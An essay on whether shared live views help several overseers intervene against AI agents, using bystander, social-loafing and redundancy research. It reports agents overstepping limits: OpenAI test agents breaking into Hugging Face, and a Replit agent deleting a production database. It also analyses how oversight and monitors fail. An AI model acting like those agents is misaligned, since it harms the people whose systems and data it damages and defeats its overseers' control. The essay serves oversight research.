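# Does giving many overseers the same view of an AI system help them intervene?

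## The steps from a warning sign to an intervention

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what it does and stepping in when it is likely to cause harm. The need for oversight has grown with AI agents, which carry out long tasks by running code, browsing the web and operating other software with little human direction. Many parties now have a reason to watch the same agents, and one proposal is to give them all the same live information. It isn't clear that this makes anyone more likely to step in, because an extra watcher may catch what the others missed but may also give each of them a reason to think someone else is handling the problem.

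In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to designate overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure; happening to see something does not make a person an overseer.

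An overseer is any person, team, organisation or automated monitor whose task is to watch an AI system and help prevent harm from it. Automated monitors fall outside Gaube and colleagues' definition, but are included here because software is often first to detect something unusual. A shared view is the same information about a system, given to several overseers at about the same time. An intervention is an act that pauses, restricts or stops the system, or that makes someone with the power to do so act. A phone call or a log entry counts only if someone with that power acts on it.

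Overseers can see a warning sign and still not intervene. In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A monitoring tool had raised an alert two weeks earlier. According to OpenAI's technical report, the on-call staff investigated and advised that the test did not need to stop.

### Who watches, and what they share

The developer's researchers see an AI system most closely, through its outputs and written reasoning. The developer's security staff monitor networks and passwords, mostly through tools that raise alerts. Cloud providers can see how much computing power a customer uses and where the traffic goes. Customers approve an agent's steps one at a time or inspect the result. Regulators check whether companies follow the law, and the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems.

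These overseers work at different speeds. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital, where a radiologist corrects one AI-written report on one patient, a system designer looks for a slow decline in accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to demand that the developer retrain the model. A screen that suits the radiologist would be little use to the compliance officer, so anyone designing a single view for everyone has to choose whose job it should fit.

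"Sharing" can also mean different arrangements. A live view lets every overseer look at any time but doesn't prompt them to. A shared alert interrupts everyone at once, and each recipient may know that the others have it too. Access on request is weaker, because whoever holds the information decides what to show an outsider and when. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days after the break-in to reconstruct what the agents had done. Two of the three work for METR, a group that evaluates AI models. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants much more access for a thorough inquiry, including the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts and interviews with staff. Access of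 this kind can establish what went wrong, but it gives overseers no shared view while the events are still happening, so they have little chance to stop them.

### Five steps, each of which can fail

Engineers who run refineries and chemical plants have long held that an alarm alone is not a safeguard. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, requires sensors and an alarm, a human operator who responds, and equipment that carries out the operator's action. The same distinction applies to AI, where an overseer may have some of these parts without the others. An outside evaluator may see everything but have neither the job of responding nor any means to stop the system. An on-call engineer may have the job but still need a manager's permission to act. A computing provider may be able to cut the power without knowing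 what the machines are doing.

The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley described five steps by which a bystander comes to help in an emergency. As *Empowering bystanders* summarises them, the person notices the event, interprets it as an emergency, takes responsibility, decides how to help, and acts. A failure at any step prevents the later ones. The steps below adapt this sequence to the overseers of an AI system.

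1. The overseer notices the sign. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe what an overseer has to follow: the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it picks and its messages to other components, all of it dense and produced faster than people can review it.
2. The overseer judges the sign dangerous. This is hard when the alarming behaviour resembles the task. An agent that probes a network during a hacking test may be doing exactly what the test asks.
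3. The overseer accepts that the matter is theirs to deal with.
4. The overseer has the authority to intervene, together with the passwords or switches that make the authority real.
5. The overseer acts before the harm.

Models of oversight often leave out the middle of this list, including the question of whose job it is to act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the sequence as detect, understand, decide, intervene, though it notes that these activities may overlap and that an automatic limit can act before anyone understands the problem. Gaube and colleagues have a similar loop, and list authority, perceived responsibility and coordination among its preconditions. The omission matters little for a lone operator, who knows the job is theirs, but a second overseer makes this less clear. When Gaube and colleagues tried their framework on a hiring system, writing down who did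 what exposed a risk of diffusion of responsibility (each person feeling less obliged to act because another could) between just two formally designated overseers. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) limits its account to a single person in charge. According to the paper, there is no technical obstacle to adding more people, but it is hard to work out who is then responsible for what.

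An overseer's chance of a successful intervention is the product of the chances at the five steps:

P(success) = P(notices) × P(judges dangerous) × P(accepts) × P(has authority) × P(acts in time)

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, based only on cases in which the overseer has completed all the earlier steps. The IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, uses the same arithmetic in its handbook on guarding nuclear sites. It calculates the chance of detecting an intruder by multiplying the chance that a sensor registers something by the chance that the operator assesses the alarm correctly.

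Suppose an overseer who has been watching an AI system alone switches to a much better display, and knows that colleagues in other organisations are looking at the same display.

| Step | Watching alone | With a shared view |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the sign | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Judges it dangerous | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accepts it as theirs | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Has the authority | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Acts in time | 0.80 | 0.80 |
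| All five | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The overseer notices 50% more signs but is a third less likely to take responsibility for them, so the overall chance of intervening stays the same. If the third figure had stayed at 0.90, that chance would have risen to 0.47. These figures are for one overseer. Several overseers could still do much better than one if their failures were unrelated, but people who look at the same screen and take each other's silence as a sign that all is well tend to fail together.

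Real cases do break down at the late steps. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 failures in interactions between people and deployed AI agents into 12 types. They separated "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" because the incidents differed in what the user could have done. The incidents come from public databases of failures, so they show that both types happen outside the laboratory, but not how many interventions succeed.

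### What counts as in time

An intervention is timely if

time to detect + time to decide + time to carry out < time until harm,

with every clock starting when the dangerous behaviour begins. Process engineers have a term for the right-hand side. EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a definition from an association of industrial equipment users, measures from the failure to the hazardous event, on the assumption that the safety function does nothing. The person at the controls gets only part of that period. EEMUA's *Operator Response Time* runs from the sounding of the alarm to the moment when action is required.

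An AI agent might take 40 minutes to get from its first improper command to deleting a company's backups. An analyst who sees the alert after 10 minutes, decides what to do in 15 and revokes the agent's passwords in 5 would finish with 10 minutes to spare. If five organisations saw the alert after only 4 minutes but took 35 to agree, on a call, that someone should act, they would still need 5 minutes to revoke the passwords. They would finish at minute 44, after the backups had been deleted.

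The IAEA handbook describes a critical detection point, the last moment when noticing an intruder still leaves enough time to interrupt them. Only chances to notice the intruder before that point count towards the chance of interruption. If an agent gives four independent signs and an overseer has a 50% chance of catching each, the overseer will catch at least one 94% of the time. If two of the four come too late, the chance of catching at least one in time is 75%. A richer live view that mostly adds late signs helps investigators but doesn't help prevention.

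AI agents can cause harm very quickly. Wang and colleagues describe how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database in July 2025. The founder learned of it when the deletion was complete. The time available to intervene depends partly on how people have set up the agent. An agent that has to pause for approval before each step gives a person time to object, while the same agent doing the same task with wider permissions may give none. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that a failure can spread through a group of agents faster than a human can intervene, and that the usual practice of passing problems up the hierarchy gets overloaded. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the Hugging Face break-in and called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents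 themselves".

Automated responders do shorten the interval, but the published timings don't cover all of it. *AIR* (2026), which describes an incident-response system for agents, separates check time (from a triggered rule to the finding that an incident has occurred), response time (containing the damage and restoring things) and eradication time (writing a new rule to prevent a repeat). The check took a small fraction of the agent's running time, whereas the response typically took about as long as the agent's own work. Timing starts only when a rule is triggered, so misbehaviour that matches no rule could go on for days without being counted in any of the three.

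Stopping an AI system late can still be worthwhile because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, stopping the source may prevent further damage even though the earlier consequences remain. A long incident therefore has a series of deadlines, one for preventing each further harm.

### Missed dangers and false stops

An overseer can miss a real danger or make a false stop, which is an intervention when nothing is wrong. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task in which the overseer gathers evidence until there is enough to justify intervening. With the same evidence, an overseer who requires less of it before intervening will miss fewer dangers but make more false stops.

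Because real dangers are rare, most interventions can be mistakes even when an overseer judges alerts well. If 5 of 1,000 alerts in a month are serious, an overseer who intervenes in 90% of the serious cases and only 2% of the harmless ones will make 4 or 5 justified stops and about 20 false ones, so roughly four in five stops are mistakes. Each false stop delays work, may cause an outage for customers, and somewhat damages the overseer's standing with colleagues. An overseer who worries about blame has good reason to wait. Everyone can see a false stop the same afternoon and knows who ordered it, while a missed danger may take weeks to come to light, if it ever does, and by then several people may have had the chance to act.

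### The dispute over sharing

Different overseers know different things, and a shared view helps them combine that knowledge. Gaube and colleagues note that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are scattered across separate systems. OpenAI did not realise that its own test was connected to the Hugging Face breach until it contacted Hugging Face about exposed passwords, as Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Overseers who already have the same facts can also decide faster, because they need no briefing before they coordinate. The argument that is hardest to answer is that a developer who alone sees the warning signs can hide them or, in good faith, convince itself that they don't matter. Diligence inside the company cannot substitute for giving outsiders the same feed, which means safety no longer depends on the developer's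 candour.

Opponents cite Mitchell and colleagues' observation that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. People who approve one request after another stop reading closely, and an overseer who knows that four others are reading may stop sooner. Psychologists have also documented the bystander effect, a reluctance to act when others are present. Even diligent overseers who are willing to act and reason sensibly may fail to intervene. An outside evaluator who receives an alert may hold back because the developer's security team probably has it too and understands the system far better. The security team may then take the evaluator's silence as an expert's reassurance, so neither stops the agent. If they do speak up, they may disagree, and a shared view gives them no way to settle whose decision stands.

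Supporters and critics of a shared view mostly focus on different steps. Sharing should help most with noticing warning signs and, when overseers have different knowledge, with judging those signs. The losses critics fear come later, in responsibility, authority and time. Anyone who measures only how many warning signs a group notices will therefore tend to overrate sharing.

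## How much more several watchers notice than one

The case for expecting several watchers to notice more than one rests on a piece of arithmetic. Suppose that each of n watchers notices a given fault with probability p, and that one watcher's lapses have nothing to do with another's. The group misses the fault only if every watcher misses it, so it notices the fault with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

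If each watcher independently has an 80% chance of noticing a fault, one watcher misses one fault in 5, two together miss one in 25, and three miss one in 125. Most of the benefit of adding watchers comes from the second, who catches an extra 16 faults in every 100. The third adds about 3 more and the fourth less than 1.

Engineers call this redundancy. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, traces the idea to a 1956 paper by the mathematician John von Neumann, who wanted to build a reliable computer from unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and taking the majority's answer. Aircraft makers now multiply the failure rates of redundant parts to persuade American regulators that a critical system will fail no more than once in a billion hours, a rate far too low to establish by testing.

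The same multiplication also increases false stops. The overseer in the earlier example made about 20 in a month of 1,000 alerts. Three such overseers, working independently and each able to stop the system, would make about 59, though they would also catch practically all five serious cases. Requiring some of them to agree before stopping the system would reduce false stops but let more real dangers through.

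The formula holds only if p stays the same for each watcher when others are also watching, and if the watchers' lapses are unrelated. Experiments on people cast doubt on the first condition, and many accidents cast doubt on the second.

### Less effort from each watcher

Social loafing means putting less effort into a task because others share it. One common explanation, from the psychologists Karau and Williams, is that people work hard on a joint task only to the extent that they expect their own work to affect the outcome. Loafing is likely when two people check a reliable machine, because one diligent checker is usually enough and the second knows that their own work will rarely change anything.

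Researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin have measured the effect in a series of experiments. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) had 36 people, nearly all students, work in a simulated control room for a chemical plant. The participants ordered chemicals, changed coolant, and monitored an automatic system that diagnosed the state of one reaction chamber after another. To check a diagnosis, they had to click on two raw readings within a few seconds. One group worked alone. In the other, each person met a partner who would do the same monitoring behind a partition, and was told that only the pair's joint result would count.

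Of 144 diagnoses, people working alone fully checked 112 on average, and people with a partner checked 85. At least one partner in each pair checked 125 on average. Two people who each checked 112, and whose misses were unrelated, would together have covered about 137. The pairs therefore achieved about half the gain expected from two independent people, and with so few participants the researchers could not distinguish that gain from chance. The gain also shrank during the session. Pairs were clearly ahead in the first two of twelve blocks, but then the people working alone improved with practice while those with partners slackened a little, and the difference nearly vanished. The session lasted 48 minutes, much less than a working shift.

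The automatic system never failed during that experiment, so the result shows how often people checked, not how many faults they caught. Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports two further experiments in which the automation did fail and some of the people with partners expected individual feedback afterwards. Of the people with partners, those who expected no feedback found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Those who expected feedback checked about as much as people working alone and found about as many failures, so two of them together noticed more than one person did.

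Participants were due to receive the feedback only after the experiment, so it cannot have taught them to monitor better during the task. Expecting feedback was enough to improve their monitoring, which suggests that the partnered participants could do the work but had lost the motivation. An organisation could also promise feedback to people who watch an AI system, though it would need to know which faults each person should have caught. Since real dangers are rare, it would probably have to plant some faults.

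Loafing has to be severe before adding a second watcher makes matters worse. If one watcher misses 20% of faults, two independent watchers do worse only if each one's miss rate rises above about 45%, because 0.45 × 0.45 is about 0.20. Each would have to go from catching 80% of faults to catching 55%, a loss of almost a third. Cymek's 25% loss is close to that. It would take each watcher from 80% to 60%, and the pair would catch 84%, only 4 percentage points more than one watcher alone. Very good watchers have less margin. If a watcher catches 95% of faults alone, a 19% loss would take each member of a pair down to 77%, and the pair would catch slightly less than 95%.

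Those participants worked in parallel and could not see what their partners had done. In contrast, an overseer who opens a dashboard that an automated monitor has marked up can see the results of an earlier check. Cymek and Manzey studied sequential checking in 2022 by having two people check the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second checkers found that the first made almost no errors, they checked less and less often. They missed more of the defects that had slipped through than people who checked alone.

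Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, replaced the first checker with a robot arm. They analysed data from 42 students who searched 320 images of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and bad soldering. The images were blurry except inside a small square that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each board the student looked at. About half the students worked alone. The rest received boards on which the robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, while those working after the robot found 3.3 and so missed more than twice as many.

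The activity records did not show this. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board in about the same time, and both said afterwards that they had tried hard and felt responsible. The researchers suspect that people working after the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered. A manager who judged overseers by their screen time or the number of files they opened would have seen no difference between the two groups.

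Social loafing may not be the whole explanation, though. For the first hour or so, the robot's partners had nothing left to find, while the people working alone kept finding defects. Having nothing to find could itself dull anyone's attention. People also don't always try less hard when they have a partner. In an earlier experiment that Cymek and colleagues describe, people packed gift bags just as fast and as accurately with a human or robot partner as they did alone. The second check was still worth having. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects and its partner added an average of 3.3, so together they caught 98%, compared with about 80% for a person working alone.

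Crews in a flight simulator gained less from a second member. Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether a second crew member protects against relying too much on automation. According to Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, 144 students flew simulated flights, 48 alone and 96 in two-person crews. An automated aid told them when an event needed a response. Six times it failed to announce a real event, and six times it gave a wrong instruction, although the other instruments on the same screen were always right. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. If each crew member had independently missed events at that rate, the crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six.

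Part of the reason may be that the co-pilots were busy with a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Skitka and colleagues also did not record who looked at which instrument, so loafing remains a guess. Both crew members may have trusted the same aid, and two people who rely on one aid to alert them will tend to miss the same events, however conscientious they are. A companion experiment with 80 students makes such trust plausible. Of the six events the aid failed to announce, students who had the aid missed 2.44 on average, and those who had never had one missed 0.18.

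### Mistakes that watchers share

A correlated error is a mistake that several overseers make together because they share a source, a method or a belief. Machines can fail together for similar reasons, and Downer gives several examples. In 1982 a British Airways jumbo jet lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean when volcanic ash clogged them. The aviation industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer of the European rocket Ariane 5 produced a number too large for it to handle and shut down. Its identical backup made the same calculation and shut down a few milliseconds later. Three engines on another airliner failed because the same maintenance staff had left the same seals out of each one.

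Engineers who want to allow for this split each component's failures into those that strike all the components at once and those that strike it alone. The same can be done for people. Let m be one watcher's miss rate, and c the share of those misses that are common to everyone. Then n watchers together miss

cm + (1 − cm) × [(1 − c)m ÷ (1 − cm)]^n

of all faults. The first term is the set of faults that nobody in the group can see. The second covers the remaining faults, where the watchers' lapses are independent and extra people help as the simple formula says.

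If m is 20% and c is 30%, the common misses are 6% of all faults. The table compares this case with the ideal one and with a group whose members are independent but each catch a quarter fewer faults than they would alone, as in Cymek's experiments.

| Watchers | Missed if independent | Missed if 30% of misses are common | Missed if each catches a quarter fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
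| 2 | 4% | 8.1% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 6.0% | 1.0% |

With three watchers, loafing and the misses common to all of them increase the number of missed faults by about the same amount. Adding more watchers can make up for loafing, provided nobody slackens further as the group grows. It does almost nothing to reduce the common misses, and a group of a thousand would still miss 6% of faults. If the common share of misses fell from 30% to 15%, three watchers would miss only about 3.5% of faults, a rate that adding watchers alone could not achieve.

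Watchers who share a source also share its false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed hundreds of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Alarms sounded at several American defence sites (UPI, 2019). The system automatically sent such warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a memorandum to President Carter published by the National Security Archive.

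The missile warning was false because a technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack into a NORAD computer, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD needed eight to be confident that no attack was under way. Those eight minutes were long enough for someone to wake Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser. According to the account that accompanies the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Brzezinski was about to call the President when he learned that the warning was false.

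An officer who called the other command centres that night for a second opinion would have found that they all agreed, but their agreement would have confirmed nothing because every centre got its picture from the same computer. A report to the U.S. Senate describes the warning system as a chain, with satellites and radars at one end, computers in the middle and command posts at the other. The error entered in the middle, so exposing it meant checking the sensors. Staff at the warning centre contacted the radar sites, which were not detecting an attack. It also helped that relations with Moscow were fairly calm and people had doubted the warning from the start. They might have been readier to believe it at a tenser time.

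The radars helped because their readings did not depend on the tape. Designers of safety systems look for this kind of independence. US Navy navigators fix a ship's position both by satellite and by taking bearings on landmarks, and trust the answer when the two agree. But full independence is hard to get. Downer reports that components with different designs fail together less often than identical ones, but more often than they would if they were independent. Engineers with similar training tend to solve a problem in similar ways, and a 20-pound swan will damage any engine designed only for birds under 4 pounds. Two AI monitors from rival companies may also tend to fail together if both learned from much the same text.

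People can even share a blind spot when they never see each other's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which passed the automatic checks but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 usable attempts at those two tasks.

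Most of the participants who missed a defect had done some checking. In 65 of the 71 tasks, people checked beyond the required test, but in 23 of those the checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent had to add up what members of a fitness club owed, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a cancelled charge would look fine, but one with a charge and an equal refund would expose the defect because the total should be zero. Across all the tasks, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect in 35 of 71 cases, but in five of those they looked at it and did not see what it meant.

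More overseers reading the same test results as these participants could have helped with at most nine of the 43 defects that survived. In five of those cases the participant misread the evidence, and in four the participant understood the problem but failed to fix it. In the other 34 cases, nobody had run a test that could reveal the defect, so extra overseers would have seen the same reassuring results. To find those defects, they would have had to read the code closely or think of a new test, and sharing a screen of results does not prompt anyone to do either.

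Working separately also has limits, because some defects are hard for nearly everyone to catch. Only 1 person in 12 caught a defect in a task about overlapping class times, while 9 in 12 caught the refund error. Putting the average catch rate of 39% into the simple formula suggests that ten people working separately would miss fewer than 1% of the defects. Calculating task by task gives about 8%, and all ten people would miss the class-times defect 42% of the time. These figures are rough because only a dozen people did each task, but the simple formula overstates how much a group would catch whenever defects differ in difficulty.

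Programming experience also made a difference. The six self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers resolved 57%, though both groups were small. Feedback may also have helped. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had fared, and the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%. That fits Cymek's finding about individual feedback, although practice could account for some of the rise.

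### Taking cues from each other

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were about as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They would usually have sincerely told a colleague that the code was all right, whether or not the defect was still there. This matters when overseers can see each other's verdicts, because sensible people take their colleagues' opinions into account.

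Suppose ten overseers look at the same alert in turn, and each can see what the earlier ones concluded. The alert is initially as likely to mean danger as not, and each person's own reading is right 80% of the time. The first two read it as harmless and report that. The third reads it as dangerous. That reading alone would put the chance of danger at 80%, but the two earlier reports bring it down to 20%. If the third overseer reports whichever answer is likelier, the report will be "harmless". The fourth can work out that the third would have reported this whatever the reading was, so the fourth learns nothing from it and is in the same position. The same is true of every later overseer, so the ten reports reflect only the first two readings.

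This is herding, and it happens here even though every overseer is careful and sensible. When the danger is real, the first two overseers will both misread it 4% of the time, and the other eight will follow them. If all ten had written down their own readings before seeing anyone else's, a majority would have called the alert harmless only 0.6% of the time. The ten people see the same alert in both cases, so the difference comes from the order of events. An overseer who would raise the alarm at a 20% chance of danger would also stop the herding, so it is most likely where false stops are embarrassing and people want to be fairly sure before they speak.

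On a live display, the earlier verdict is often just that nobody has raised a concern. Silence is weaker evidence than a stated opinion, because a silent colleague may not have looked or may be waiting to see what others do, but people still tend to find it reassuring. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, describes what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which bystanders assume that nothing is wrong because nobody else looks concerned.

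### Whether extra watchers can make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that an extra watcher can do harm, not just waste money. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US government to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan warned that this could make the sites less secure.

One of Sagan's reasons is that an extra component can bring down the whole system. Downer illustrates this with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a 10% chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With four engines instead of two, it is much less likely that all of them fail, but an explosion is more likely. As a result, a two-engine plane is lost on about 2.8% of flights and a four-engine plane on about 3.9%. In a guard force, the equivalent of the exploding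 engine is a guard who works for the terrorists. For an AI system, it might be an outside overseer whose password to the live feed is obtained by an attacker.

Sagan also expected people to take more risks once they felt protected. Downer gives the example of NASA, which had long known that the rubber seals on the space shuttle's boosters were troublesome. It kept flying until the *Challenger* disaster, partly because every seal had a backup. An AI company might similarly give an agent wider permissions because five organisations are watching it.

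The reason closest to the Berlin experiments is what Sagan calls social shirking, the belief that somebody else will take up the slack. Sagan modelled it with a guard who is 75% effective alone, and supposed that each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the conclusion depends heavily on that choice. Bunn tried a version in which each newcomer reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, and a milder one with 5%. The combined chance that at least one guard does the job then looks like this:

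| Guards | Minus 15 points each time | Minus 15% each time | Minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, a sixth guard makes the whole force useless. In the middle version, effectiveness also declines eventually as guards are added, but slowly. Bunn found Sagan's version hard to reconcile with the many sites around the world that employ large guard forces, whose managers presumably have some idea of what works. He added that a larger force can make individual guards better. Guards at some American plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might give them a reason to stay. A larger force can also require two people to be present for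 all critical jobs, which limits what a traitor can do.

Ghaffarzadegan simulated the argument on a computer, with managers who keep hiring guards until they feel secure. Infiltrators made security worse as the force grew. Shirking alone did not, but it wasted a good deal of effort and increased the damage from infiltrators. This supports Bunn less than it seems to, because a guard's effectiveness in the simulation cannot fall below 55% of normal, which rules out the collapse that Sagan feared. A short theoretical paper, *Redundancy and Reliability*, supports Sagan, at least about what is possible. In its model, a system with more redundancy can be less reliable purely because its members leave the work to each other.

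The experiments can settle only the top of Bunn's table. Sagan assumed that adding a second guard would make each guard a fifth less effective, and Cymek's participants were a quarter less effective in pairs, so Sagan was, if anything, too optimistic about pairs. But the table's three columns differ least for pairs, and evidence on larger groups is thin. Skitka cites an experiment in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone at spotting brief flashes on a screen, but that doesn't show what effect a fifth or tenth watcher would have.

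Bunn proposed collecting data instead of arguing from first principles. American nuclear sites already stage mock attacks, and researchers could compare how guard forces of different sizes perform in them. Researchers could test oversight of an AI system in a similar way, by planting known faults and varying how many overseers watch the same feed. Until someone does that with groups of five or ten, the first and last columns are both guesses about how a large group of overseers would behave.

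## Whether people act when others have seen the same thing

Catching a fault helps only if someone acts on it, and each person who caught it may leave that to the others. This bystander effect can arise even when people only know that others are aware of the problem. It lowers the chance that a given person acts. Oversight by a group depends on the chance that at least one overseer acts, which can rise even as each becomes less willing.

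Interest in the subject goes back to 1964, when the New York Times reported that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in Queens without helping. The report was mostly wrong. The psychologist Steven Pinker writes in Behavioral Scientist that only six people witnessed parts of the attack, two called the police, and a neighbour held Genovese until an ambulance came. The experiments that followed are much better evidence of how bystanders behave than the murder is.

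### The seizure on the intercom

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) invited students at New York University to talk about their personal problems. Each student sat alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, and took turns speaking with what seemed to be other students but were recordings. One speaker mentioned having seizures. On his next turn, he stammered, begged for help, choked and went quiet.

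Some students thought nobody else was listening, while others believed that one or four more students could hear the same thing. Only the victim's microphone was on, so the students couldn't discuss it or find out whether anyone had already gone for help. The experimenter had promised not to listen. A student who wanted to help had to leave the room and find an assistant at the end of the corridor.

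By the time the voice cut out, after about two minutes, 85% of the students who thought they were the only listener had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four. The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 students, so the 31% was four people. Every student who thought they were alone eventually reported the seizure, but only 62% of those who thought four others were listening did. No student who had failed to report it within three minutes did so later.

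If n such people had really been listening and each had decided independently, the chance that at least one would help is 1 − (1 − p)^n. This is the same formula as for noticing a fault, except that p is now each person's chance of acting.

| People who heard the seizure | Each person acts | At least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Each person's reluctance almost exactly cancels the benefit of having more people. Darley and Latané did the same calculation for earlier moments in the seizure and found that after 45 seconds, the victim had about a 50% chance of having been helped if one person was listening, and no chance if five were. After the first minute, help was likely however many people were listening. This delay matters a lot if an AI agent will do its damage in the first minute, but hardly at all if the damage takes a day.

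The formula assumes that the listeners decide independently. That was reasonable in the intercom experiment, because nobody could see how anyone else was reacting, but it fails badly when people share a room. In another of Latané and Darley's experiments, smoke came into a room where people were sitting. According to *Bystander Apathy*, an essay on this research, 75% of people who were alone left to report it. When three people who knew nothing of the experiment sat together, someone reported the smoke only 38% of the time, about half as often as a person alone. If the three had decided independently, and each had been as likely to act as a person alone, someone would have reported it 98% of the time. Even if each had been as reluctant as the students with four other listeners, independent decisions would have led to a report 67% of the time.

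### Why people hold back

*The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) lists psychologists' three usual explanations for the effect: diffusion of responsibility, pluralistic ignorance, and evaluation apprehension, which is the fear of looking foolish if it turns out nobody needed help.

These three effects depend on different information. Responsibility can diffuse once people know that others are aware of the problem, which was all that the students on the intercom knew. Pluralistic ignorance requires people to see each other's calm, as they could in the smoky room, where only 10% of people reported the smoke when they were with two actors who ignored it. People fear looking foolish when others can see what they do. A dashboard that only lists who is logged on could therefore diffuse responsibility. A chat window in which nobody sounds worried would add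 false reassurance, and a public log of who ordered each false stop would make people afraid of being wrong.

Many of the students who failed to report the seizure had trembling hands and sweating palms, and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané had the impression that these students had never decided against helping and were still torn when the experiment ended. The students also said that the other listeners hadn't affected their behaviour, which the results contradict. An organisation therefore shouldn't put much weight on what its overseers say about whether they rely on each other.

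People can have good reasons for holding back. *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?* points out that the quality of help may improve if those who hold back are the people least able to help. But reporting a problem takes much less skill than fixing it. Darley and Latané also made this distinction, and anyone in their experiment could have walked down the corridor to find the assistant. In one version, students thought the other listener was a premedical student who had worked in an emergency ward, and they reported the seizure just as readily. Only five students took part in that version, so it can't rule out a modest effect.

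### Later experiments and real fights

Latané and Nida reviewed the experiments in 1981. Barleben and O’Mahony's *Bystander Effect* reports that people helped more often alone than in groups in 48 of 56 comparisons. About 75% of people helped when alone, and fewer than 53% helped when in groups. If two people each had an independent 53% chance of helping, the victim would have a 78% chance of getting help, barely more than the 75% chance with one person alone.

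*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by 0.35 standard deviations. If 75% of people would help when alone, about 61% would help in a group at that effect size. The effect was smaller in dangerous emergencies, which Fischer and colleagues attribute to people recognising them faster and more clearly. It was also smaller when the bystanders weren't strangers, and larger when the others were passive actors or only virtually present.

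Most of this counts against a shared view of an AI system, because the warning signs are often ambiguous. Overseers in different organisations may also never have met, and they see each other only as names on a screen. Regular joint exercises might help by letting them get to know each other.

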